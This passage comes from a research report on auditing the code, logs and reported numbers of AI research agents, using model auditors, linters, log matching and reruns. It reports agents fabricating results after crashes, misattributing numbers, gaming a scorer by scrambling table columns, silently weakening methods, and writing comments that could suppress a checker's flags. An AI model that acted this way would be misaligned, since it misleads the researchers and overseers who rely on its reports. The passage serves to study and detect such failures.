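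Dong also had a model add one rule to the specification for each of 32 missed programs, after showing it the failing inputs but not the expected outputs. The auditor then diagnosed 9 of the 32, compared with none under the original wording or with a placebo addition of the same length. In the other 23 cases, the model's rule contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes came from only five problems, and a test that accounts for this gives p = 0.0625, so the result could still be due to chance.

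Experiment code is often loosely specified. A methods section might call for "mean accuracy" without stating whether to average over examples or batches, although anyone in the field would expect examples. An auditor has to supply such conventions itself, and where there is no settled convention, two competent people may disagree about whether the code has a bug.

### The wording of the task

Adding one sentence to the rulebook for Dong's auditor, telling it to find what the visible tests don't cover, raised recall over eight readings from 30.0% to 60.9%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 16.0% to 36.7%. In a separate comparison, where the research model revised its code after an audit, the added sentence raised the share of programs that then passed the hidden tests by 5.4 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 12.1, so it isn't clear that the extra flags led to better code.

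Dong's second study used SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems from 16 scientific subfields into steps. Each step is a function with numerical tests written by scientists. The same model wrote the programs, and Dong used 81 that failed their tests and 150 that passed. The auditor saw the problem, the step and the code, but not the tests.

At first the task text opened with the whole research problem, and the auditor flagged most of the programs, correct or not. It sometimes objected that a single step didn't solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the text to name the step's function as the deliverable, moved the description of the problem to the end as context, and told the auditor not to hold the earlier functions against the program. With the code unchanged, the share of correct programs flagged fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, and recall fell from 87.7% to 72.8%.

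The table gives the main results from both studies. The last column shows how much a flag multiplies the odds of a defect.

| Code and instructions | Readings | Recall (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General code | 1 | 10.7 | about 4.5 | × 2.4 |
| General code | 8 | 30.0 | 16.0 | × 1.9 |
| General code, added sentence | 8 | 60.9 | 36.7 | × 1.7 |
| General code, gpt-6-astra as auditor | 4 | 32.7 | 10.7 | × 3.1 |
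| SciCode, whole problem as the task | 8 | 87.7 | 68.7 | × 1.3 |
| SciCode, step as the task | 8 | 72.8 | 36.0 | × 2.0 |
| SciCode, step as the task | 1 | 61.7 | 19.8 | × 3.1 |

Naming the step made a flag much more informative. The drop in false alarms is well supported, but the drop in recall is less certain (p = 0.0625). Dong changed several parts of the text at once and ran the two versions one after the other, so the study can't show which change mattered. It does show that an auditor needs to know what the author was supposed to deliver, so someone auditing an unfinished project should say which parts are finished.

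For SciCode, reading once gave a better balance of correct flags to false alarms than reading eight times. If one step in ten were defective, about 26% of the steps flagged in a single reading would be defective, compared with 18% of those flagged in at least one of eight readings. The extra readings would catch another 11% of the defective steps but also flag another 16% of the sound ones.

SciCode's programs presumably include many cruder mistakes, which could explain the higher recall even if scientific code is no easier to audit. The defective general-purpose programs had already passed one set of tests, which removed the obvious failures, but the SciCode programs had passed none.

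Some of the SciCode labels are also wrong. Dong cites *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an expert audit that found self-contradictory specifications, reference answers that nobody can reproduce, and tolerances so tight that the tests reject correct solutions. Some of the 81 "defective" programs may be sound. If a fifth of them were, and the auditor flagged those at the same 36.0% rate as other sound code, its recall on the real defects would be about 82%. But the auditor might flag sound programs more often when their specifications are contradictory, and then the corrected recall would rise less, or even fall.

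Dong read 20 of the auditor's flags on correct SciCode programs. Some pointed to real differences between the code and the instructions, and others to contradictions within the benchmark, so the 36.0% probably overstates how often the auditor was wrong. False alarms seem to be common in similar tests too. Dong cites a study of statistical scripts by Chelate and Heuer, in which model reviewers caught planted flaws almost every time but flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

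Both of Dong's studies used individual functions, but misaligned labels and leaky splits often arise between functions or files. Mhatre, Nader and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (2025) that ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA 4 did well on short snippets and worse on large production code. Those models are now old, but Dong also warns that the function-level results don't establish how well an auditor would do on changes to a large program.

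### One question for each bug

An auditor can also check for known bugs by answering a separate question about each. The linter (code-scanning program) *scicode-lint* works this way. Large Claude models wrote its questions in advance for 66 bug patterns, and a small model with 8 billion parameters answers each question about a single file. One question is whether the code computes the statistics for scaling from data that includes test samples. The question includes signs of the bug and some harmless cases to ignore.

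The linter was 97.7% accurate on its own test files. The best outside check used notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle in which people had labeled the leaks. The linter found every case of preprocessing leakage, the type that includes scaling before the split, and 65% of its flags for that type were correct. For repeated use of the same test data, 80% of its flags were correct, but it found only 18% of the cases. It failed to detect overlap leakage, the flaw in the 91% classifier example.

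On code from 38 published papers, the model that judged the linter's findings accepted 85 of 137 (62%). The linter's developer had refined its questions over three rounds using these same papers. Rejected findings fell from 408 to 45 over those rounds, but accepted ones also fell, from 116 to 85, so the refinement probably lowered recall somewhat. On papers not used in the refinement, precision was 54%.

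Precision was lowest for findings that the linter rated critical, such as data leakage. The judge accepted only 5 of these 21 findings, compared with about 70% of the rest. Many of the accepted findings were problems that don't affect a paper's results, such as slow loops or a saved model that won't load on a computer without a GPU. So the 75% of papers with suitable files that had at least one accepted finding did not necessarily all have wrong results.

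The gap between the 24% for critical findings and the 65% for preprocessing leakage on Kaggle may come partly from a lower base rate of leaks in published code. The code also differs, and a single file may not show where the data came from.

A model may not be the best tool for some of these bugs. *scicode-lint* acknowledges that conventional programs that trace how data flows through code are currently more precise for the few types of leakage they cover. One such program, by Yang and colleagues, reached 92.9% accuracy on its validation set. These programs are also less likely to drop a finding because of a comment in the code. In its question on scaling, *scicode-lint* instructs the model to ignore code whose comments say the choice is intentional. This is reasonable when scientists check their own scripts, but a research agent writes the comments as well as the code, and such a comment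 above a leaky line could be enough to suppress the flag.

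## Checking reported numbers against the logs

A research agent can write correct code, run it, and still report the wrong number. The number is fabricated if no run produced it, and misattributed if it came from a different experiment, metric or run. Misattributed numbers are harder to catch by searching the files, because they do appear there.

Early evaluations of research agents did not separate invented numbers from real numbers reported for the wrong setting. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested the first version of The AI Scientist on a project about energy-efficient recommender systems. Seven of the twelve experiments ran, and four of the seven resulting papers contained what Beel and colleagues call incorrect or hallucinated numbers. One experiment should have compared four settings of a parameter, but the code kept the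 parameter at 2 throughout. Any score for the other three settings would have come from a real run with the parameter at 2.

### Matching one number

Suppose a paper has a table with one row for each of three random seeds, and the row for seed 3 gives a test accuracy of 0.873. The result files contain these values:

| Run | Test accuracy in the result file |
|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.8731 |
| Seed 2 | 0.8540 |
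| Seed 3 | 0.8412 |

Checking the number takes four steps:

1. Extract it from the paper, along with its number of decimals and the text that identifies it. Here that is 0.873, three decimals, "seed 3" and "test accuracy".
2. Find the candidates, which are all the values in the result files that round to 0.873. The accuracy for seed 1 does, and so might a training loss somewhere in the log.
3. Decide which run and metric the paper means. Here it is the test accuracy of seed 3.
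4. Compare the reported number with the recorded one. The file for seed 3 has 0.8412, which is lower by 0.0318, and rounding to three decimals explains a difference of at most 0.0005.

So the number is misattributed. An auditor that stopped searching after the second step would have accepted it, because 0.8731 is in the files. If the agent averages the rows of its table, it will also report a mean accuracy of 0.867 instead of 0.856.

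A tolerance of 5% in the last step would let the 0.873 pass even against the correct entry, since the two differ by only 3.8%. A comparison with a log can use a strict tolerance, because the paper and the log should contain the same value up to rounding, but a comparison with a rerun needs a looser one. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) rerun agents' programs, compare the scores with those in the papers, and adapt the tolerance to the noise in the scoring program.

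The third step is usually the hardest, because a sentence in a paper rarely includes the name of the file its number came from. One solution is to make the agent record the source as it writes. In CrossAudit, the research agent of Meng and colleagues tags each factual claim with a log line or an entry in a score file, and fixed code checks the tags. A second check follows after the paper is drafted, because paraphrasing and rounding can still introduce errors. None of the other four research agents they evaluated leaves such records. The method also depends on the agent choosing the right source. If it cited the file for seed 1 as the source of the 0.873, a check that only looks for the number in the cited place would pass the claim.

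### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labeled by hand 256 numbers from 18 papers that agents had written for a benchmark of open research problems. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results. The annotators traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result in the agent's files, found 47 only in the wrong place, and found no source for the remaining 6.

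Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the files but belonged to something else. The sample was not representative of all the numbers in the papers, and after correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated the share at 81%.

Some of these errors would change a reader's conclusion. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the baseline's fidelity. Another reported an error of 0.045, which was the standard deviation from a different experiment. In a third, the agent reported a single seed's result as the average over three seeds.

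Some of the six numbers without a source came from earlier literature, and the agent had apparently calculated others while writing and never saved them, so the six were not necessarily fabricated.

Two of the paper's authors labeled the numbers without seeing the verdicts of the automatic checker described below. They agreed on 41 of the 48 numbers that both labeled, and on 45 after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules. That annotator also relabeled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels and gave the same answer for 15. All five changes were toward "wrong source", so the count of 158 traceable numbers may be slightly too high.

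### Context scores and decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then built a checker that traces numbers with fixed code, without a model. It collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It searches for matches only in files such as logs and results tables, because a number in the agent's notes or code is not evidence that an experiment produced it. A value matches if it rounds to the reported number, including after conversion to a percentage, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%.

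For each match, the checker compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that identify the value in the file, such as its column name and file path. The context score is

score = words in common / √(words in the paper's context × distinct words in both contexts together)

The score is 1 if the two sets of words are identical and 0 if they share none. An entropy of 0.8749 bits matched a value of 0.87487 under the name `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38. A result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring was a configuration setting at 0.11. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12, so it certified the entropy but not the 0.1000. The annotators' labels agreed with both decisions.

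In a large set of results, almost any number may match a value with a suitable name. The checker therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different values. For 0.873, the decoys run from 0.863 to 0.883 in steps of 0.002, leaving out 0.873 itself. If 0.871 and 0.875 also have well-named matches, a match for 0.873 is weak evidence for the claim, so the checker certifies a number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

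Alfaqeeh and colleagues also measured how often a match is a coincidence. They made each reported number wrong by shifting it seven units in its last digit, then ran the checker on the altered numbers. The table shows what each version of the check accepted.

| Check | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value is anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
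| Context score only | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| Decoys only | 104 | 16 | 3.8% |
| Context score and decoys | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

Searching the logs for the bare value is nearly useless because it accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers, with rates between 87% and 95% depending on the sample. The context score rejects most of these. The decoys add little on the labeled numbers, but they reject most of the altered values that the context score accepts, so they would be more useful if an agent made numbers up.

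Plain word matching also did better than sentence embeddings, which measure similarity of meaning. At equal precision, the word-matching checker certified 57 of 129 numbers and the embeddings certified 21. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this to the names in result files, where a single exact word can distinguish a standard deviation from a mean.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labeled results, and 78 of those 85 were traceable (92%, with a 95% interval from 84% to 97%). Its coverage, the share of all results that it certifies, is only 23%. The share is higher in the labeled sample because the sample was deliberately chosen to include many certified numbers.

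A number that the checker does not certify may still be correct. Of the 126 uncertified numbers in the sample, 80 were traceable. Often the right entry was in the log, but the sentence reporting the number listed several results, so its wording did not match any single entry well. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also distinguish claims that conflict with the record from claims that the record is too thin to check. But their main measure counts both. For one research agent, it reached 100% on 16 claims about its code, although the audit had confirmed no mismatch in any of them.

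The checker can also certify a number from the wrong run. Suppose the table cell with the 0.873 supplies the words "ours", "seed", "3", "test" and "accuracy", and the entry for seed 1 supplies "seed", "1", "test" and "accuracy". They share three words and have six distinct words in total, so the score is 3/√(5 × 6), or 0.55, far above the threshold. None of the decoys matches another seed's accuracy, so the checker would probably certify the number. It scores only entries whose value matches, so it never scores the 0.8412 recorded for seed 3. Some of its seven wrong certifications may be mistakes of this kind.

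The altered values also weaken the finding that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed. About 87% of the altered values matched something in the files by accident. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, one would therefore expect about 46 to match something, and the annotators found 47 in the wrong place. One of these, an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, matched only a line recording a time of 1.57 seconds, which looks more like a coincidence than a misattribution.

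The evidence that at least some of the numbers were misattributed is stronger. Sixteen of the 53 (30%) scored higher than all their decoys, compared with 3.8% of the altered values. Without the seven that the checker certified, which the sample over-represents, the share is still 9 of 46 (20%). Some errors, such as reporting a baseline's score for the proposed method, are also easier to explain as mix-ups than as inventions. So misattribution seems to be common, but the true share could be well below 81%.

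### A model given the same evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5. It received the annotators' written guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries from the files. Unlike the annotators, it could not open any other files.

The model accepted about 150 of the 158 traceable numbers, nearly twice as many as the checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed. The model's acceptances were still almost as reliable as the checker's (89% correct, compared with 92%) because it accepted many more numbers overall.

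For finding errors, the model did better. If every number that a method does not accept counts as a flag, then in the labeled sample:

| Method | Unsupported numbers flagged | Traceable numbers flagged | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 46 of 53 (87%) | 80 of 158 (51%) | × 1.7 |
| Model | 34 of 53 (64%) | about 8 of 158 (5%) | × 13 |

A person who looked up only the numbers the model flagged would check about 42, find 34 errors and miss 19 others. With the checker, the same person would check 126 numbers and find 46 errors.

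The methods work well together. On the 129 numbers not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify the numbers it can, then using a model to decide which of the rest a person should look at first. The model still depends on the checker to find candidate entries. If the checker doesn't supply the entry for seed 3, the model has no direct way to determine that the accuracy should be 0.841.

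### Errors that every file repeats

All of these methods compare the paper with the result files, so they can't detect errors in those files. Dong tested this in a study of reported results, using 74 correct SciCode programs with short numerical outputs. Dong packaged each program with its inputs, a script to run it, the log, a results file that cites the log, and a one-paragraph report that cites the source of every number.

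Dong also made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 of the copies, the files disagreed with one another. For example, the report had two digits swapped, or gave the value from another test case. In the other 25, Dong multiplied the result by 1,000 or changed it by 5%, and wrote the same wrong value into the log, the results file and the report.

CrossAudit's source-matching code caught all 49 mismatches and flagged no clean package. As expected, it caught none of the 25 consistent errors, because a wrong value passes the check if the cited source contains it too.

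If a reported number matches the log, the agent copied it correctly. If the citation also points to the right run and metric, the number was not misattributed. A match does not show that the program computed the number, that the data was real or that the experiment was valid. The log would be stronger evidence if the agent could not edit it, but a script could still print a made-up score.

The model auditor, gpt-5.6-terra, read each package four times and flagged 23 of the 25 consistent errors. It usually worked out the answer from the code and the inputs. For example, one program computed the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, for two small distributions. The model calculated a value of 1, but the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags rested on wrong calculations, leaving 21 that were sound. The results don't show how well the model would do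 on the 49 mismatches by itself, because its prompt included the source-matching code's findings.

The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages. Dong read these flags and found that 8 were correct. Seven reports stated that the program had run on the inputs in a particular file, when the inputs were in the function call. Some packages also had wrong unit labels. The other 4 flags were false alarms, so the false-alarm rate was about 5% instead of 16%.

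These results probably don't carry over to large experiments. Each program returned at most ten numbers, and the model could often work them out by hand, but nobody can do that for the accuracy of a neural network after ten hours of training. If an agent adds three points to that accuracy in every file, nothing in the code will contradict the altered number.

Agents have also invented whole sets of results. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the coding agent Claude Code, using the now old model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run experiments for ten machine-learning tasks. In eight of them, the agent reported results from synthesized or placeholder data. It often did this after the real experiment crashed, even when it had been instructed not to fabricate results.

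A script that simulates an experiment can write its scores to a log, so comparing the paper with the log won't reveal the simulation. The low number of missing values in the sample of Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out this kind of fabrication, because their annotators called a number traceable if the right entry in the files supported it, whether or not a real experiment produced that entry.

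Readers can sometimes spot invented results in a paper because they are implausible. One reviewer for Chen and colleagues objected that random sampling should score close to 0.5, not the reported 0.65. But the model judges, which also had the code and logs, found more of the invented results than the human reviewers, who mostly read the papers.

Rerunning the program is a more direct test for a value that somebody has changed in every file. In Dong's study, a rerun exposed 70 of the 74 faulty copies. It missed the other four because of the tolerance in `np.allclose`, the function Dong used to compare the outputs. By default, the function treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁸ plus a small fraction of their size. For example, if a program returns 3 × 10⁻¹² and the report gives 3 × 10⁻⁹, the function treats them as equal because they differ by less than 10⁻⁸, even though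 the reported value is a thousand times too large.

Two of the four outputs were zero apart from rounding error, so the mistake hardly matters there, but it would matter for a quantity whose exact value was nonzero but equally small. A purely relative tolerance would catch the mistake, but it would also fail correct reruns where the exact answer is zero, because rounding error can differ by any factor between computers.

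## Auditors that rerun and change the code

An auditor that can run an experiment can also change it and see whether the result changes as it should. Each kind of doubt calls for a different probe:

| Doubt | Probe | Result that supports the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The program only loads saved numbers | Delete the results and rerun on a clean machine | The program fails or writes no score |
| The gain was luck | Repeat the runs with other seeds | The gain shrinks or disappears |
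| Test labels reach the training step | Shuffle the labels and rerun everything | Accuracy stays above chance |
| The new component does nothing | Remove it and rerun | The score stays the same |
| The agent scored its own work wrongly | Run the benchmark's official scorer | The two scores differ |

Rerunning the code with a different seed often exposes a score that the agent typed in, because that score stays exactly the same. A program that ignores its seed may also produce the same score each time. Deleting the results and rerunning the code doesn't expose a typed-in score, because the script will print it again.

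Rerunning the code with new seeds also helps an auditor estimate how much of a gain could be luck. Suppose a new method scores 84% and the baseline 83%, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so a one-point gain could easily be chance. With ten seeds for each method, the standard deviation of the average difference is about 0.36 points, and a one-point gain is hard to explain by chance.

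If removing a component leaves the score identical to the last digit, the component probably never ran. A small change is harder to interpret. Removing a layer can alter the random numbers the rest of the program receives, so the score may move slightly even if the layer was useless.

### Shuffling the labels

Suppose the table behind the 91% classifier has 1,000 rows, half in each of two classes, and the program uses 200 of them for testing. The auditor shuffles the label column before the program reads it, which leaves no real pattern to learn. A sound program should then get about half of the test rows right. The standard deviation of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so about 95% of runs will score between 43% and 57%.

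The leaky program also trains on the test rows and their shuffled labels. If the classifier memorizes 80% of those labels and guesses the rest, it scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. This result shows that the program can reach 90% without learning anything useful, even if the auditor hasn't yet found the faulty line.

A simpler classifier might hide the leak. A linear model with ten features can't memorize 1,000 shuffled labels, so it would correctly classify only about 54% of its own training rows, which is within the range for a sound program on a single shuffle. Averaging over 25 shuffles reduces the standard deviation to 0.7 points, which makes 54% clearly above chance.

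The probe can also detect selective reporting if the auditor repeats the whole selection. When an agent tries twenty variants on shuffled labels and keeps the best test score, that score will average about 57%, assuming the variants' errors are independent. If the auditor reran only the winning variant on freshly shuffled labels, it would score about 50% and the auditor would miss the problem.

Shuffling the labels can miss leaks that don't involve them. Scaling the data before the split, for example, uses only the other columns, so accuracy on shuffled labels stays at chance. The probe can also miss the drone-video leak, where similar frames are in both the training and test sets. If the auditor shuffles the labels frame by frame, two similar frames usually get unrelated labels, so memorizing one doesn't help with the other. Shuffling the labels between whole clips would keep neighboring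 frames' labels together and expose the leak.

Chance accuracy depends on how the rows are split between classes. If 90% of the rows belong to one class, a program can score 90% on shuffled labels by always guessing that class. The original 91% is then only one percentage point above this baseline, whether or not there was a leak.

### Flawed code that reproduces its numbers

Published auditing systems mostly use simpler probes: they rerun programs, apply official scorers and write new tests.

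When an agent's code runs, rerunning it often gives the same number. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, had six language models propose small follow-up experiments to recent papers and set a threshold for each result in advance. Separate agents using Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote and ran the code. Kanke then deleted the results and ran the code again on a new machine. Of the 407 experiments with a value from both runs, 335 gave exactly the same value, and in 403 both values fell on the same side of the threshold.

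The agents were told that their results would be deleted, so the study can't show how often a surprise rerun would expose invented numbers. Kanke also points out that the rerun uses the agent's own code, including any bugs.

ReAgent, an auditing system that Shen and colleagues presented in September 2026, reads research code as well as rerunning it. It lists the claims in a paper written by an AI agent, with their datasets, settings and reported results, and finds the code behind each claim. One auditing agent then plans what to run, and another installs the software, fetches the data and runs the experiment. The second agent may fix a file path or a dependency, but may not change the method.

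The test set was 96 repositories written by AutoSOTA, an automated research system. Three Claude models searched them for possible mismatches between paper and code. Three of ReAgent's developers checked the models' findings, inspected the repositories in which the models had found nothing, and concluded that 28 of the 96 had at least one mismatch. The most common kinds were a method whose main steps differed from the paper's description (10 cases) and leakage (7 cases).

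Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with the coding agent Codex and with a reading-only auditor adapted from Luo and colleagues. All three used GPT-5.4. The false alarms below were calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

| Auditor | Flawed repositories flagged (of 28) | Other repositories flagged (of 68) | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 (82%) | 16 (24%) | × 3.5 |
| Codex | 19 (68%) | 47 (69%) | × 1.0 |
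| Reading-only auditor | 28 (100%) | 66 (97%) | × 1.0 |

Flags from Codex and the reading-only auditor carried almost no information. Codex could also run the code, so the ability to run code was not enough to make an auditor's flags informative. Some of these flags may still have pointed to real problems, because the auditor adapted from Luo and colleagues looks for several pitfalls that Shen and colleagues didn't count as mismatches.

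ReAgent's figures in the table come from its reading stage, before it ran any code. It then reran the code to judge a separate question, whether the code supports the reported results, and was right for 87 of the 96 repositories, compared with 76 for Codex. Always answering "no" would have been right for 63, because the reported numbers could be reproduced for only 33 repositories.

Of the 33 that reproduced, eight (24%) had a mismatch between paper and code, compared with 20 of the 63 (32%) that did not reproduce. A successful rerun was therefore weak evidence that the code did what the paper described. ReAgent's reading stage caught seven of the eight mismatches in the group that reproduced.

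All these results come from ReAgent's developers, who also chose the repositories and decided which were flawed. A test by another group, with its own labels, would be stronger evidence.

An official scorer can also miss invalid solutions. In May 2026, Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five research agents, including their own agent, ScientistOne. The papers dealt with five problems in computer systems, each with a fixed scoring program. In one problem, the agent had to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. Three agents wrote code that raised the score by moving values into the wrong columns, which destroyed the meaning of the table. The scorer checked the number of rows and the total number of characters, but not whether each value was still in its own column.

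A solution by the agent DeepScientist scored 0.697 this way, and the score passed the rerun. Meng and colleagues also had language models check the code for violations of the task's rules, and took a majority vote among several readings. The vote caught the trick in only one of the three papers that used it. In DeepScientist's paper, two of five readings flagged it, and in ScientistOne's own paper, only one did. Acting on any single flag would have caught all three, but would presumably also have raised more false alarms.

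Rescoring was more useful against misattributed numbers. Across the four problems whose scores didn't depend on machine speed, 42 of 60 papers passed. Seven of the 12 papers by The AI Scientist v2 failed, and in four of those the model writing the paper had taken a better-looking score from another experiment. One paper reported 25.39, but the submitted solution scored 22.79. A search of the logs would have found the 25.39, because the agent had obtained it in an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes part of the method.

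### Whether the code matches the described method

A paper can report a nearly correct score even when its code doesn't use the method it describes. One paper by the agent AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 3,311 for scheduling database transactions, and the official scorer gave 3,214 on average. The paper described a fast way of encoding conflicts between transactions and a quick formula that replaced the full simulation. The code instead used ordinary Python sets and ran the full simulator at every step.

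Meng and colleagues looked for such cases by having a language model compare each method section with the code, again by majority vote. The model classified 39 of the 75 papers as faithful to the code, including 14 of ScientistOne's 15. People checked every flag about scores and rule violations, but only a sample of the judgments about methods. Nobody measured how many errors the audit missed, so its recall is unknown. The team also compared its own agent with competitors it had adapted to these tasks itself.

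ABE-Ralph, which *Beyond Execution* introduced in August 2026 for reproducing published papers, turns the description into requirements before an agent writes any code. A file lists the required dataset and its minimum size, the parts of the model, the baselines and the measures of success. For U-Net, an image model, the required parts might include the decoder and skip connections, which pass detail from early layers to later ones.

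After the run, ABE-Ralph compares the results with the published numbers, has a model compare the code and logs with the requirements, and parses the code to check that the required parts are there. The requirements also limit how an agent may respond to a crash. If a program runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink the images from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels.

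The checks found at least one problem in 17 of 30 reproduction runs. Agents left experiments incomplete in 16 runs, weakened the procedure without reporting it in six, and replaced a central part of the method in five. In one run, the text-generation code didn't work, so the agent substituted a lookup of exactly matching strings, and the results still looked acceptable. In another, a download failed and the agent trained from scratch a model that should have started from pretrained weights.

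The main results count the problems that ABE-Ralph found but include neither recall nor a false-alarm rate. At least some flags did not reflect scientific errors. One agent computed the correct scores but saved them under unexpected names, so the checker reported errors. Again, only ABE-Ralph's developers tested it in these results, and the system guided the runs that it audited.

Kanke measured both recall and the false-alarm rate, on a very small sample. Claude Sonnet 5.5 planted one defect in each of ten finished experiments and rewrote the notes to omit it. Kanke reran the altered code, so the logs came from the flawed program and contained no traces of editing. Three auditors (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) then read the code, notes and outputs, without tools. By majority vote, they flagged eight of the ten altered experiments and none of the ten originals. The 95% interval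 for recall is 44% to 97%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%.

The same auditors often disagreed about whether an experiment had followed its plan. Kanke measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between pairs of auditors ranged from 0.09 to 0.32 on whether an experiment had followed its plan, and from 0.44 to 0.66 on whether the evidence was valid.

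Two auditors can agree on most experiments and still have a kappa of 0.09 if most of the experiments are faithful. Suppose each auditor rejects 10 of 100 experiments. At that kappa, they would agree on about 84 of the 100, but only about two of the ten that each rejects would be the same, compared with one by chance. A person who received both lists of rejections would have little reason to trust either.

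Some of the disagreement may come from the question the auditors were asked. They had to call an experiment unfaithful if a departure from the plan "plausibly changed the reported value", which is hard to judge by reading. An auditor that can run the code could undo the departure, rerun the experiment and see whether the value changes.

### Findings that come with a failing test

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the auditor to prove each finding with a test. The system, also called TestJack, audits programs that coding agents wrote for benchmarks and that passed the official tests. It prepares three copies of the project: one with the agent's changes, one with a correct reference solution, and one with neither. The auditor, GPT-5.5, lists the task's requirements, looks for any that the official tests don't cover, and writes a test for each suspected error.

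A finding counts only if the test fails on the agent's program and passes on the reference solution. A second agent must also agree that the task requires the behavior being tested. In one case, the official tests checked only that one piece of compressed data was shorter than another. The audited agent shortened its data by cutting off the end, which made it invalid. A test that tries to decompress the data fails on the agent's program, and anyone who doubts the finding can rerun the test.

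TestJack rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of the 4,487 programs that had passed. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened Python tasks, to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where only 28 programs had passed. These figures don't give the auditor's recall or false-alarm rate, because there were no independent labels for which programs were wrong.

A cheaper version audits up to three programs per task in depth and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, it cost $4,037, or 84.6% less than the full audit. This implies that the full audit cost about $26,000, or $9 per program. The cheaper version also rejected 72.4% of the programs that the full audit had rejected, but only 49.2% of its rejections matched the full audit's.

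Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to behavior that the task implied without stating. If more than half of the models skip a requirement that is only implied, the full audit attributes the omission to the task description and doesn't reject a program for skipping it. This rule is sensible for vague instructions, but it also means that a real mistake isn't counted against a program if most models make it.

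New research has no reference solution, so an auditor of experiments can't use this method directly. The auditor can sometimes use an answer known for another reason, such as chance accuracy on shuffled labels or the result of a small case worked out by hand. One such case is the 130 predictions in unequal batches, for which the faulty code prints 83.3% instead of 75.4%.

### When the rerun itself goes wrong

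Running the code often takes a lot of compute. Kanke's reruns took about eight minutes of GPU time on average, but the study limited every experiment to 45 minutes on one machine. If a model takes ten hours to train, running ten seeds each for the method and the baseline takes 200 hours, and 25 label shuffles take another 250.

An auditor that shrinks an experiment to save time can reach the wrong conclusion. In tests by Shen and colleagues, Codex simplified an experiment because of its computing limits and concluded that it could not verify a reported improvement from 99.31 to 99.42. ReAgent ran the official procedure and got 99.42. *Beyond Execution* describes a more serious case, in which simple image encoders did better than U-Net in small runs, reversing the original paper's conclusion. An auditor that relied on those runs would have rejected a claim that may hold at full size.

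Missing files prevent many reruns. AutoSOTA released 188 repositories, but Shen and colleagues excluded 79 because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable, and another 13 because the paper or the code was missing. ReAgent could complete a run for only 73 of the remaining 96. Its results therefore apply to the half of the collection that was easiest to check.

Randomness makes it harder to decide whether a rerun matches the reported score. Meng and colleagues ran each official scorer five times and accepted a difference of up to 1% or three standard deviations, whichever was larger. The paper that reported 3,311 was off by 3.0%, just outside this limit. Its score came from a scheduler whose random choices had no fixed seed, so noise may explain some of the difference. A wider limit would reject fewer scores because of noise, but it would also accept more exaggerated ones.

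The auditor can also make mistakes in setting up the experiment. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 solutions crashed in the audit because they needed helper files that were missing when each solution ran by itself. Two papers by The AI Scientist v2 failed because the program tuned its settings only when an environment variable was set to a particular value, and it was set differently on the auditors' machine. In one, the score was 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without.

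Meng and colleagues checked the failures by hand and say they found no false positives. This is true in the sense that the submitted solutions did not produce the reported scores under the audit's conditions. But a mismatch caused by a missing file or a different setting doesn't show that the agent misreported what it had measured, and a reader who sees only "mismatch" could easily conclude that it did.

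ReAgent handled a similar case better. A paper reported an image quality of 32.24 decibels, and the rerun gave 30.66. ReAgent found that a file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so it could run only the evaluation stage. It labeled the result Blocked instead of Mismatched. When an auditor finds no such explanation, it can rerun a baseline with a well-established score on the same machine. If the baseline's score is also wrong, the fault is probably in the setup.

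## Records too long to read reliably

Rerunning a research agent's code tests the reported result but doesn't show how many other results the agent obtained first, or whether it changed the measure of success after seeing the scores. That evidence is in the logs and the trace, which are often too long for a model to read reliably in one pass.

### How long the records are

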